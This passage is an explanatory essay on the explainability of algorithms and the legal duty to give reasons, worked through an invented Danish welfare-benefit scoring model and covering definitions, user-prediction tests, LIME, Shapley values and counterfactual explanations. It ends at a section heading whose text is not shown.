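# Explainability of Algorithms and the Legal Duty to Give Reasons

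## A machine-assisted decision and the two questions it raises

Explainability is the degree to which humans can interpret the internal working of an algorithm. Computer scientists use the word mostly for software whose calculations people find hard to follow. The duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a decision-maker, typically a public authority, to state the facts and legal grounds on which a decision rests. Both become relevant whenever an authority uses software to help decide about someone's benefit, permit or tax bill. People then ask for "an explanation", and lawyers and engineers disagree about what would count as one. A small case from Danish welfare law makes the disagreement easier to follow.

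### The rule on lost earnings

Danish municipalities compensate parents who lose income because they care for a seriously ill or disabled child at home. The rule is now in section 87 of the Child's Act (*barnets lov*), according to the social ministry's official guidance, *Vejledning om hjælp og støtte til børn og unge med funktionsnedsættelse* (Social- og Boligministeriet, 2024). The municipal council must cover the lost earnings of a person who supports a child under 18 at home if the child has a substantial and permanent loss of physical or mental function or a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". Care at home must also be a necessary consequence of the child's condition, and the mother or father must be the most suitable person to provide it. The payment is based on the parent's earlier gross income, up to a ceiling of 35,247 kroner a month in 2024, and can replace anything from a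 few hours' pay a week to a full-time wage. Section 87 still governed the benefit in 2026, according to a briefing for Copenhagen's social affairs committee, *Orientering om betingelser for tabt arbejdsfortjeneste og udviklingen i antal af borgere* (Københavns Kommune, 2026).

The English phrase "serious, chronic or long-term illness" can mislead, because its comma suggests that any one of the three adjectives is enough. The Danish text has no such comma, and its word for "serious" (*indgribende*, literally "intrusive") modifies both "chronic" and "long-term". Ankestyrelsen, the national appeals board for social cases, confirms this in *Juridisk serviceeftersyn om personkredsen for tabt arbejdsfortjeneste* (2025), a review of municipal decisions that quotes the board's earlier ruling that the illness must be both long-term and serious.

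Regulation partly defines the adjectives. A ministerial order of August 2025, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om tilskud til pasning af børn og unge med handicap*, defines them for a related benefit with the same test. An illness is serious if it has grave effects on daily life, chronic if it normally lasts several years from its onset, and long-term if doctors or caseworkers would normally expect it to last a year or more. The ministry's guidance loosens the long-term requirement slightly by not excluding support for an illness that will probably end sooner. It also makes clear that a diagnosis is neither necessary nor sufficient for a family to qualify.

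Two cases show how caseworkers apply this. In the first, the parents of a child with anxiety and school refusal applied, and a doctor expected the anxiety to last six to twelve months. The municipality refused because the illness was not long-term, and Ankestyrelsen agreed. In the second, ruling C-25-02, Ankestyrelsen turned down the mother of a premature baby. The board accepted that premature babies run a higher risk of severe complications from infections, and that keeping this one at home for some months after maternity leave was sensible. But the general risk was not enough, because nobody had found a serious chronic or long-term illness in this child.

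### An invented scoring model

Now suppose that a municipality has more claims than its caseworkers can read and brings in a scoring tool. The tool described here is invented, and so are all its numbers. It uses three facts about the child's past twelve months:

score = −2.0 + 0.08 × hospital nights + 0.5 × long-term prescriptions + 0.03 × school days missed

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The municipality approves a claim if the probability is 0.5 or more. One applicant is a parent whose child spent 5 nights in hospital, has 1 long-term prescription and missed 10 days of school.

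| Item | This child | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.0 |
| Hospital nights | 5 | 0.08 | +0.4 |
| Long-term prescriptions | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| School days missed | 10 | 0.03 | +0.3 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.8** |

A score of −0.8 gives a probability of 0.31, and the municipality refuses the claim.

The example illustrates most of the vocabulary of machine learning. An *algorithm* is a fixed series of steps for computing something. The example contains two algorithms, one that found the numbers in the formula and a later one that works out the score for a new claim. The formula with its numbers filled in is the *model*. The three facts about the child are *features*, and the number that multiplies a feature is its *weight*, which statisticians call a coefficient. The cut-off of 0.5 is the *threshold*.

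This kind of model is called logistic regression. The second line of the formula converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, so a claim passes when the three features together contribute at least 2.0. Each additional prescription adds 0.5 to the score, but its effect on the probability depends on the child's starting score. A second prescription would raise the probability from 0.31 to 0.43 for the child in the example, while a first prescription would raise it from 0.12 to only 0.18 for a child whose features are all zero.

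The weights come from *training*. The municipality supplies a file of old claims, each with its three feature values and a label, "granted" or "refused". The training algorithm searches for the weights that bring the model's outputs as close as possible to those labels. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023), an article written for lawyers, describes this as the optimisation problem of finding the function that minimises a *loss*, a number that grows as predictions get further from recorded outcomes. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a person's height, the loss is often the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. For a model that predicts a probability p, a common choice is −ln(p) when the old claim was granted and −ln(1−p) when it was refused. For an old claim with the same figures as our parent's, the model gives 0.31.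 That claim adds 0.37 to the total loss if caseworkers refused it and 1.17 if they granted it. Training adjusts the weights until the total over all the old claims stops falling.

Training also determines what the 0.31 means. It estimates how often caseworkers granted past claims that resembled this one on three counts, not how likely it is that the child's illness is serious. Babic and Cohen illustrate the same gap with a fictitious law school that wants software to pick "admissible" students. Because no one can measure admissibility, the school settles for predicting law-school grades from undergraduate grades and an entrance test. Public bodies face this problem all the time. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a paper on machine learning in the public sector, counts it among the central challenges, because policy aims are complex and ambiguous and a model needs them in explicit, formal terms.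 Municipal databases record hospital nights, but none has a column for "grave effects on daily life".

Past grants are also an unreliable proxy because caseworkers make mistakes. Ankestyrelsen reviewed 64 decisions on this benefit from six municipalities and found at least one legal flaw in 27. It would have overturned 21 on appeal, sending 15 back for a new decision and changing the outcome in six. The board warns against generalising from this small sample to the whole country, though it recognises the same problems from its appeals work. A model trained on files like these would learn from flawed and sound decisions alike, because the label "refused" is the same in both.

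A weight records only an association in old files, and the prescription feature shows how much that association can differ from the legal rule. In the invented model, each long-term prescription raises the probability of approval, which is statistically plausible because sicker children take more medicine. Under the board's rulings, however, a drug that works well can count against the claim, because caseworkers must normally judge how a child functions while taking the medicine. The exceptions are when stopping it would be acutely life-threatening or would soon cause a substantial and lasting loss of function.

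The model described so far has three weights and a starting value. A neural network may have millions of weights, arranged in many layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between layers, so a single feature can affect the output along a very large number of paths. One can read off from the table above what five nights in hospital contributed, but no one can read that off from the weights of such a network.

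### Prediction, policy, decision and intervention

The model produced a *prediction*, the number 0.31. The municipality's *policy* that claims below 0.5 fail turned that prediction into a refusal.

Officials have to choose the policy, because it cannot be derived from the training data. With a threshold of 0.3, the same model and the same child would have led to an approval. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if wrongly refusing a family is as bad as wrongly paying one. If the municipality thought a wrongful refusal was three times as bad, then, assuming the probability p can be taken at face value, it should approve whenever 3 × p exceeds 1 − p. That means approving whenever p is above 0.25, so our parent would get the money. Officials could also use the score only to sort claims, approving those above 0.8 and sending the rest to a caseworker. These policies all use the same model, so checking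 its accuracy would not reveal which one the municipality had adopted.

The *decision* is the refusal of this parent's claim. It is the municipality's act and has legal effects, whether a caseworker signed the letter or the software sent it without anyone reading it. Parents can appeal it to Ankestyrelsen under section 144 of the Child's Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026 (Retsinformation, 2026).

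The *intervention* is what the decision then does to the family. A parent who receives the payment can cut working hours, while one who is refused may go back to full-time work and find someone else to mind the child, or stay at home and live on less. The model was not trained to predict these effects. Its labels record only whether caseworkers granted old claims, not how the children fared afterwards.

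Interventions can also distort later predictions. According to Social- og Boligministeriet, one purpose of the benefit is to keep the child's condition from getting worse. For a hypothetical child with 15 hospital nights, 1 prescription and 10 missed school days, the score is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the municipality pays. With a parent at home, the child does better and spends only 5 nights in hospital the next year. If the municipality runs the model again at the yearly follow-up, the probability is 0.31 and the family loses the support because it worked. This can happen even if the model has no fault and matches the old caseworkers' decisions very well. The problem is that the municipality is using a prediction about past files as a standing policy, and the policy itself changes the families' circumstances.

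### What the parent may ask

The refusal arrives and the parent wants to know why. That could mean either of two things.

The question *How did the system arrive at this?* calls for a causal explanation, an account of what produced the outcome. That account covers the figures that went into the formula and where they came from, the version of the weights in use that day, the sum, and the threshold. The software's developers might well ask the same question if the tool began to behave oddly, even if they had no interest in Danish law.

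*Why is this the right decision under the law?* This question is about how section 87 applies to one child. The answer depends on how the illness affects the child's days, how long it will probably last, whether the child needs care at home, and whether a parent should be the one to give it. Such an answer is a justification, an account of why the outcome is acceptable under a norm, here a legal one. The parent could have asked a caseworker with a paper file the same question thirty years ago.

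Which question matters more to the parent depends on what has gone wrong. If the hospital's register is missing ten of the 15 nights the child spent there, the parent will want to see the figures used in the calculation. Suppose instead that every figure is correct, but the child has seizures that rarely lead to a hospital stay and make it impossible to leave him or her alone for an hour. That parent accepts the calculation but objects that the municipality has refused to pay even though the child is seriously ill.

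## What explainability means and how it comes in degrees

Explainability is high for the invented scoring tool and low for a neural network with millions of weights. Cases in between are harder to place because almost every word of the definition, "the degree to which humans can interpret the internal working of an algorithm", is ambiguous.

### The definition word by word

Babic and Cohen place models on a spectrum of interpretability, from a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) with only two or three questions to an image-recognition network with millions of parameters. They doubt that anyone can state necessary and sufficient conditions for a model to count as interpretable, and fall back on an American judge's remark in an obscenity case, "I know it when I see it". A municipality that orders "explainable" software would therefore have to specify how explainable it must be, and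 to whom, since the supplier of nearly any model can claim some degree of explainability.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts instead with a yes-or-no test. A system must supply some evidence or reasoning about its output or its process. The explanation need not be correct or intelligible at this step, so a refusal letter full of wrong and unreadable statistics would pass. Two further principles are matters of degree. One is whether the intended audience understands the explanation, and the other is its faithfulness, meaning how far it matches what actually produced the output. These can conflict, because a full account may be too technical for most readers, while a short, clear one leaves things out.

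People differ in what they can follow and in what they want to know. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, accounts for this by defining explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". That audience may be developers, auditors, regulators or the person about whom the system produces an output. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) summarises Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability exists only for a specific audience with specific goals and is not an intrinsic property of a model.

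A developer who knows statistics can tell from the weight of 0.5 on prescriptions in the Danish example that each extra prescription multiplies the odds of approval (the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal) by about 1.65, whatever the child's other figures. The parent would find it more useful to know that a second prescription would not have changed the result. An auditor who suspects that the tool treats rare illnesses badly would learn little from either fact and would want the results for thousands of claims. A judge might ask whether the number of prescriptions should affect the decision at all. Babic and Cohen point out that even calling logistic regression interpretable assumes a good deal of statistical knowledge. The same formula is therefore more explainable to the developer than to the parent.

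The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an account its audience cannot follow still counts as an explanation, as Yeung and Weller (2018) recount in *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*. An explanation of laser radiation meant for university students is still an explanation when given to primary school children, though a bad one for them. That seems right, and it means that an authority can truthfully say it has explained its software even if the affected person understands it no better than before.

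"Interpret" can mean following a mechanism or understanding what a result means. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic. People can have one without the other. For example, a parent might follow every step of the arithmetic and still mistake 0.31 for the chance that the child is seriously ill.

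The remaining term is "internal working". Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a model's functionality, the calculations inside it, from its behaviour, the outputs that users can see. For the layers of functionality, Mittelstadt adopts the terms of the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton: *simulatability* for understanding the model as a whole, *decomposability* for understanding its separate components, and *algorithmic transparency* for understanding the training procedure. None of these covers the threshold, which officials chose, or the register that supplied the number of hospital nights. An official could therefore explain the model completely and leave out the threshold that turned the score into a refusal. To be useful to an affected person, "internal working" has to be read as covering everything from the stored record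 to the final output, including the threshold.

### What rival definitions ask people to understand

Some definitions focus on causes. Mittelstadt calls a model fully interpretable if a human can understand "the full set of causes of a given output", and refers to the computer scientist Tim Miller, who asks how far an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This is close to defining explainability as the degree to which humans can interpret a system's internal workings, but it focuses on a single result. It also includes causes outside the model, such as a clerk's typing error in the hospital register that leads to a refusal. Taken literally, "the full set of causes" is a very demanding standard. In the Danish example, it would include the old case files that fixed the weights and the habits of the caseworkers who decided those cases.

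Broniatowski quotes a less demanding definition from the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, for whom interpretability is the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition doesn't require the explanation to be faithful, so an understandable summary that misdescribes the calculation could satisfy it. Broniatowski also quotes Gilpin and colleagues, for whom a good explanation is one after which people "can no longer keep asking why". This test is rather lenient, since people may stop asking for reasons other than understanding, such as fatigue.

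The standards bodies have varied in what they say an explanation should help people understand. ISO/IEC 22989, their vocabulary standard for AI, ties explainability to expressing the important factors that influence a system's results in a way humans can understand, according to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company Orange. A list of factors, such as hospital nights, prescriptions and school days, would meet that definition. The 2025 specification refers to "reasons" for behaviour, which sounds more demanding, but in a March 2025 draft of it, ISO/IEC accept two kinds of reason. The first is a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's choice, and the second is information sufficient to choose the same output, with no assumption about what the system used. An engineer could supply the second kind by naming facts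 that would have been enough for a refusal, even if the software never used them. The draft calls the second kind a "justification", although the term doesn't concern whether the outcome is legally acceptable.

### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

The field has three main terms for making software understandable but no agreement on what each one means. ISO/IEC concede "a certain terminological inconsistency" and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term, partly because regulators attach different labels to their requirements. NIST has changed how it uses "transparency". In a draft taxonomy of AI risks, NIST (2021) used the term for whether a system's output lets people evaluate compliance. Two years later, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which includes the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), used it for the availability of information about a system and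 its outputs. NIST is now revising the framework again.

| Source | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Weller | People can inspect the inner details, for example the code | No separate definition | An individual can understand why a particular output came out |
| Mittelstadt | Information on how people design, test and govern the system | No separate definition | How the model functions or produced an output |
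| NIST, 2021 draft | The output is enough to evaluate compliance | People can easily understand the model's operations | The output helps someone make a meaningful decision |
| NIST, 2023 | "What happened" in the system | "How" the system made a decision | "Why" it made the decision, and what that means to the user |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 draft | Appropriate information reaches the relevant stakeholders | An audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | The model's own structure holds its criteria in an intelligible form |
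| Babic and Cohen | Much the same as interpretability | A second, simpler model imitates a black box | An ordinary person can understand how each input contributes |

A campaigner who wins a promise of "transparency" might receive source code under the first definition, and under the second a description of who tested the software and when. A family could not learn from either how the software reached its result. The term "transparency" is clearest when it refers only to disclosure, meaning that information about a system reaches people outside the team that built it, whether or not they understand it.

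NIST's "why" is narrower than the question a refused parent asks about the law. NIST's interpretability concerns the meaning of AI systems' output "in the context of their designed functional purposes", that is, what the systems were designed to do. Knowing that a tool was built to find claims resembling past grants helps a parent make sense of 0.31, but does not establish that section 87 of the Child's Act permits the refusal.

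The disagreement with Babic and Cohen is about more than terminology. They hold that explainability "does not lie anywhere on the interpretability spectrum". They mean post hoc explanation, in which a separate method is applied after the fact to build a simple model, h, whose outputs match those of a black box, f, as closely as possible. People can read h, but f remains as opaque as before. And h cannot match f everywhere, because then it would be f.

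This describes the technique correctly, and it shows why a readable copy should not automatically count as understanding the original. But the copy can still be informative. If the municipality ran a neural network, and a three-line formula matched its results on nearly all claims of a certain type, a caseworker who knew the formula would know something true about how the network treats those claims. How much the caseworker would know about the network's internal workings depends on whether the formula also reflects how the network reaches its results, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Treating explainability as a matter of degree leaves room for such partial knowledge, and Babic and Cohen's objection is then a warning that the degree may be much lower than a neat formula suggests.

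### Measuring the degree

If explainability depends on people, measuring it means testing them. The most common test is whether they can predict the model's output. Phillips and colleagues describe a strict version, in which a person takes the same input as the model, understands the model's parameters, and works out the output in a reasonable time. The ISO/IEC draft requires people to do this mentally. Most caseworkers would pass this test for the Danish score only if they could use a pencil.

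*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) sets out two forms of the test, following work by Hase and Bansal from 2020. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees the original input, its output and the explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. For example, a caseworker could be asked what would happen if the refused family's child had three long-term prescriptions instead of one. The score would rise by 1.0 to +0.2, the probability would become 0.55, and the municipality would pay. Counterfactual questions are closer to what families want to know, and are harder to answer by luck or by memorising past cases.

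A raw percentage of correct predictions is weak evidence of understanding, however. If the municipality refuses 70 of every 100 claims, someone who always guesses "refused" will be right 70 per cent of the time without understanding anything. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) deals with this by measuring accuracy twice. The study collected large language models' answers and explanations for yes-or-no questions that call for some unstated general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The part with human participants used GPT-4, an old model by 2026. Participants saw a question, the model's answer (the instructions called the model a "robot") and an altered version of the question. They had to predict the model's answer to the altered version, whatever they believed the right answer to be, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.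 They did this first without an explanation and then with one. There were 50 starting questions, each altered in seven ways, making 350 follow-up questions. An explanation's usefulness is the accuracy in the second phase minus the accuracy in the first, and by this measure the explanations helped people predict the model.

Hong and Roth ran the same comparison with two other language models in place of the human participants. With the explanations, the weaker model's predictions improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted many answers unaided. On one type of altered question, it was right 62.7 per cent of the time before it saw any explanation, against 40.5 per cent for the weaker model. The result illustrates how an explanation's usefulness depends on its audience, even though neither audience here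 was human.

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without showing how the model produces them. Hong and Roth start from earlier evidence that language models' explanations of their own answers may not reflect the process behind those answers. But if a model writes that laptops are a modern invention, a reader can still guess how it will answer a question about Plato and a telephone. A good score on a prediction test is therefore weaker evidence of explainability when the explanation is text the model wrote about itself than when it is the formula the computer ran.

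Experimenters also have to separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of its subject. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a test in which people looked at explanations from a model that identifies birds, then chose a species. A choice counted as successful simulation if it matched the model's, even where the model was wrong. The researchers separately counted how often people chose the true species, since a good birdwatcher can name the bird and still fail to foresee the model's mistake. They also asked people to rate their confidence on a four-point scale. For the model IsoPartFormer, average confidence was 2.95 when people answered correctly and 2.32 when they did not. This gap is modest, so an authority should not conclude that people understand its software just because they say they do.

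A third kind of test checks whether people notice when something has gone wrong. In the Danish example, an experimenter could change 15 hospital nights to 5 in some of the files and count how many of the changes caseworkers catch. An older experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, on a model that predicted house prices, suggests that openness does not always help. Participants estimated both what the model would predict and what the house was worth, so they could disagree with the model. Phillips and colleagues report that people could sometimes simulate a less transparent model better than a more transparent one, possibly because of "information overload". Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people who saw the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes.

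All this takes time and paid participants, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the outputs of the first, and uses its success to estimate how useful different explanations would be to humans. The second model has the same architecture as the first, which makes it a questionable substitute for a caseworker or a parent. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises the more general problem that language models acting as test subjects can predict correctly without using the explanation, which makes it seem more useful than it is. These substitutes can weed out bad explanations cheaply, but claims about what humans can interpret ultimately need to be tested on humans.

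### Whether it is one property

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that "interpretability" names a single property, arguing that it and related terms lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as showing that a decision is justified or does not discriminate, and that they should pursue those aims directly.

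The experiments give her some support. Suppose caseworkers can predict tool A's results more accurately but catch more faulty records with tool B. Which tool is more explainable then depends on the caseworkers' job. A is better if they advise families before an application, and B is better if they check results before the letters go out. Some of the studies that Phillips and colleagues survey also measured response time and perceived difficulty, which could produce another ranking.

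The word is still useful. "More explainable" makes sense once the audience and the task are fixed, just as people can tell good maps from bad ones once they know the journey, even though a good map for drivers may be useless to hikers. Many comparisons also come out the same for almost any audience and task, and the three-weight formula is more explainable than the neural network for all of them. Krishnan's other point still holds, though. A group that suspects the tool of disadvantaging children with epilepsy can learn a great deal by comparing results across many claims, and may never need to interpret a weight.

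### Three hard cases

The first example is a decision tree with thousands of branches. Textbooks treat decision trees as a standard example of an interpretable model, and each question in this one might be clear, such as whether the child spent more than ten nights in hospital. If the questions divide the branches evenly, a tree with 4,096 end points needs only 12 questions to reach any one of them. A refused family could read its own 12 answers on half a page. That is an excellent local explanation, meaning an explanation of a single output. A global explanation, of how the model behaves in general, is harder to give because nobody can keep 4,096 paths in mind. Mittelstadt notes that people can grasp a whole model only if it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions.

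The family's half page also has limits. To see what would happen if one answer changed, someone has to follow the new branch, which may lead to quite different questions. Nor does the half page show that families with nearly identical circumstances went down another branch and got the money. In Lipton's terms, the tree is decomposable but not simulatable as a whole. Its explainability is high for a parent checking the facts in one case but low for an auditor checking whether the municipality treats similar families alike.

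A simple formula over meaningless features has the opposite problem. Imagine that the municipality replaces its three features with two called V17 and V32:

score = −1.0 + 0.7 × V17 − 0.4 × V32

For a child with V17 = 1.2 and V32 = 0.6, the score is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40, so the municipality refuses. Anyone can reproduce this calculation and answer any "what if" question about the two numbers. The formula would do better than the tree on a prediction test. But V17 is the output of another program that turns the caseworker's notes into numbers, and nobody can say what it stands for. The parent cannot tell whether 1.2 is right, or which fact about the child could change it.

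This model does not meet Lipton's standard of decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation "admits an intuitive explanation". ISO/IEC's specification likewise lists "legible" and "meaningful" models under separate headings. Its draft adds that a model's input features need not correspond to what a user entered, because the data can pass through several layers of processing first. The best answer to the puzzle may therefore be that the formula looks simple only because someone has defined the algorithm to exclude the complex processing that comes before it. If the internal working includes the program that produced V17, the system as a whole has a low degree of explainability for everyone, including its developers.

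Finally, suppose that a municipality publishes its neural network in full, including the code and all ten million weights. Someone who read one weight per second without a break would finish in about 116 days and learn nothing about the refusal. The ISO/IEC draft calls a system a *closed box* if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an *opaque box* if people cannot understand its structure even with full access. After publication, the network is no longer closed, but it is still opaque. Conversely, a secret formula with three weights is closed but not opaque, and disclosing it on a single sheet of paper would make it explainable to the parent. Size matters more here than mathematical form, since even linear models can have millions of features, as Babic and Cohen point out.

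So the published network is highly transparent, in the sense that its weights are disclosed, but barely explainable to anyone who only reads the file. Outside researchers can use the weights to test methods for summarising the network's behaviour or breaking down its calculations. A method that works would make the network more explainable without changing its weights.

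## How a model's inner working is made readable

Engineers can keep a model simple enough to read, or they can build whatever works best and study it afterwards with a separate method. Most post hoc explanations of single decisions come from LIME, Shapley values or counterfactuals, which change a model's inputs and observe its output. A younger field examines the internal parts of neural networks. The invented benefit score is a good test case for the older methods because anyone can compare their explanations with the score's formula.

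### Models simple enough to read

The benefit score has three weights and a starting value, so it needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that models for decisions such as bail and parole should be readable in this way. If a simpler model built to imitate a black box agrees with it in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the people who receive its explanations cannot tell which group they are in.

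Rudin also argued that the black box often brings no benefit. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin and her colleagues found a short rule that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin argued that such rules exist because many different models are usually almost equally accurate on the same set of records, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

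Researchers disagree about whether simpler models are less accurate. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, state the common view that deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler models, which is why people want post hoc explanations. Both sides can be right about different data. Rudin's claim is strongest for records whose columns already mean something, such as age or nights in hospital, while a short formula applied to the raw pixels of an X-ray would do badly. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, writes that banks often choose simple scoring algorithms anyway because their staff find them easy to work with.

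A municipality could settle the question for its own files by training both kinds of model and comparing them on claims left out of the training data. If the network matched the caseworkers' decisions on 84 per cent of these claims and the formula on 83 per cent, the difference would be ten families in every thousand. That might overstate the loss from using the formula, because some of the old decisions were legally flawed and matching them more closely does not necessarily mean deciding better.

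Being able to read a weight doesn't explain why it has that value. If children with many hospital nights also tend to have many prescriptions, training could shift some of the weight from one feature to the other and match the old decisions almost as well. Two municipalities with similar files might therefore get weights of 0.08 and 0.05 for a night in hospital, and neither number would measure how much hospital care matters.

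### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple model that only has to be right near one case. For the refused child with 5 hospital nights, 1 prescription and 10 missed school days, it works like this:

1. The program makes up several thousand similar children, for example one with 7 nights, 1 prescription and 4 missed days.
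2. It runs each of them through the black box and records the probability.
3. It gives each made-up child a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one.
4. It fits a simple formula to the weighted results. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the black box, z runs over the made-up children, and π(z) is the closeness weight, commonly exp(−D² / σ²) for a child at distance D from the real one. A larger σ makes the neighbourhood wider. L is the simple model's total squared error, weighted so that errors on nearby children count most. Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example the number of features g uses.

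With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME would find the slope of the benefit model at this child's position. There, the probability rises by about 0.017 per hospital night, 0.107 per prescription and 0.006 per missed school day. These figures are correct for small changes. But for ten more nights they give a rise of 0.17, from 0.31 to 0.48, which would mean another refusal. The benefit model itself gives 0.50, so the municipality pays. A wider neighbourhood would produce different coefficients, and no theorem determines the right width.

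The made-up cases can also be impossible. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, warns that on census data LIME can create people with two occupations or none, unless the engineer sets it up to change a whole occupation at a time. When LIME creates such cases, its simple formula partly describes how the black box treats people who could not exist.

### Shapley values

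LIME asks what small changes would do. Shapley values instead divide up the gap between this child's score and the average score of some reference group. The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In machine learning, the features are the players:

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

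The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this child's values and the rest have values from the reference group. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature j switches from the reference values to the child's. That change can depend on which features have already switched, so the formula averages it over every order in which the features could switch. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when S has two.

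The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to the score only for children with both a long hospital stay and many missed school days, and nobody in the reference group had either. For a child with both, the feature switched first adds nothing and the second adds 0.6, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.3.

The benefit score has no interactions, which makes the calculation much shorter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two properties of Shapley values. They are *complete*, meaning that the contributions add up to the model's output minus the average output. They are also *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution is what it would be on its own. For the benefit score, each feature's contribution is therefore its weight times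 the difference between the child's value and the reference average.

The remaining choice is the reference group. One option is all the families who received the benefit last year, who might have averaged 12 hospital nights, 2 prescriptions and 20 missed school days. Another is only the families who received it for illnesses that doctors mostly treat outside hospital, who might have averaged 6 hospital nights, 2 prescriptions and 30 missed school days. A third is an imaginary child with zero for all three.

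| Feature | This child | Weight | Reference 12 / 2 / 20 | Reference 6 / 2 / 30 | Reference 0 / 0 / 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital nights | 5 | 0.08 | **−0.56** | −0.08 | +0.40 |
| Prescriptions | 1 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | **+0.50** |
| School days missed | 10 | 0.03 | −0.30 | **−0.60** | +0.30 |
| Total | | | −1.36 | −1.18 | +1.20 |
| Average score of the reference | | | +0.56 | +0.38 | −2.00 |

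In every column, the total plus the reference score gives this child's −0.8. The model, the child and the refusal stay the same, but the largest contribution comes from hospital nights in the first comparison, school absence in the second and prescriptions in the third, where all three features count in the family's favour. A letter could correctly name either "too few nights in hospital" or school absence as the main factor, as long as it also stated the comparison. The choice between them can't be made mathematically, because the family might reasonably want to know how it differs from either group.

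The signs are easy to misread too. The −0.56 for hospital nights means that the child had fewer nights than average, which lowered the score relative to the average. In this model another night always raises the score, so the minus sign doesn't mean that more nights would lower it.

The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of features. Three features have eight subsets, 12 have 4,096, and 30 have more than a billion. The popular software package SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, includes a version called KernelSHAP that estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Patel used 1,500 subsets and 40 reference people per explanation, which required up to 60,000 runs of the model. Because the subsets are sampled, repeating the estimate can give slightly different values.

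### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes the technique as a search for the closest alternative input, or at least a sufficiently close one, that leads to a different decision. Nobody has to see the formula, because a program can keep trying altered claims until one passes.

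The refused family needed another 0.8 on the score. Ten more hospital nights, at 0.08 each, would have added exactly that and reversed the refusal. Two more prescriptions, 27 more missed school days, or one more prescription and four more nights would also have reversed it. Many counterfactuals are therefore true, and which one is "closest" depends on how the program measures distance. If it counts raw units, the smallest change to a single feature is two prescriptions. If it divides each change by how much families typically differ, say by ten nights, one prescription and 15 school days, the smallest is ten nights, at 1.0 typical differences, compared with 1.8 for school days and 2.0 for prescriptions.

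A counterfactual is easy to understand and to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered claim. But it leaves out nearly everything else the model does, and it may not help anyone act. Górski distinguishes counterfactuals from *actionable recourse* with the example of a rejected borrower, who cannot become younger but might be able to cancel some credit cards. The parent in the benefit example has no such recourse, because nobody should try to prolong a child's hospital stay by ten nights.

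### How often the methods disagree

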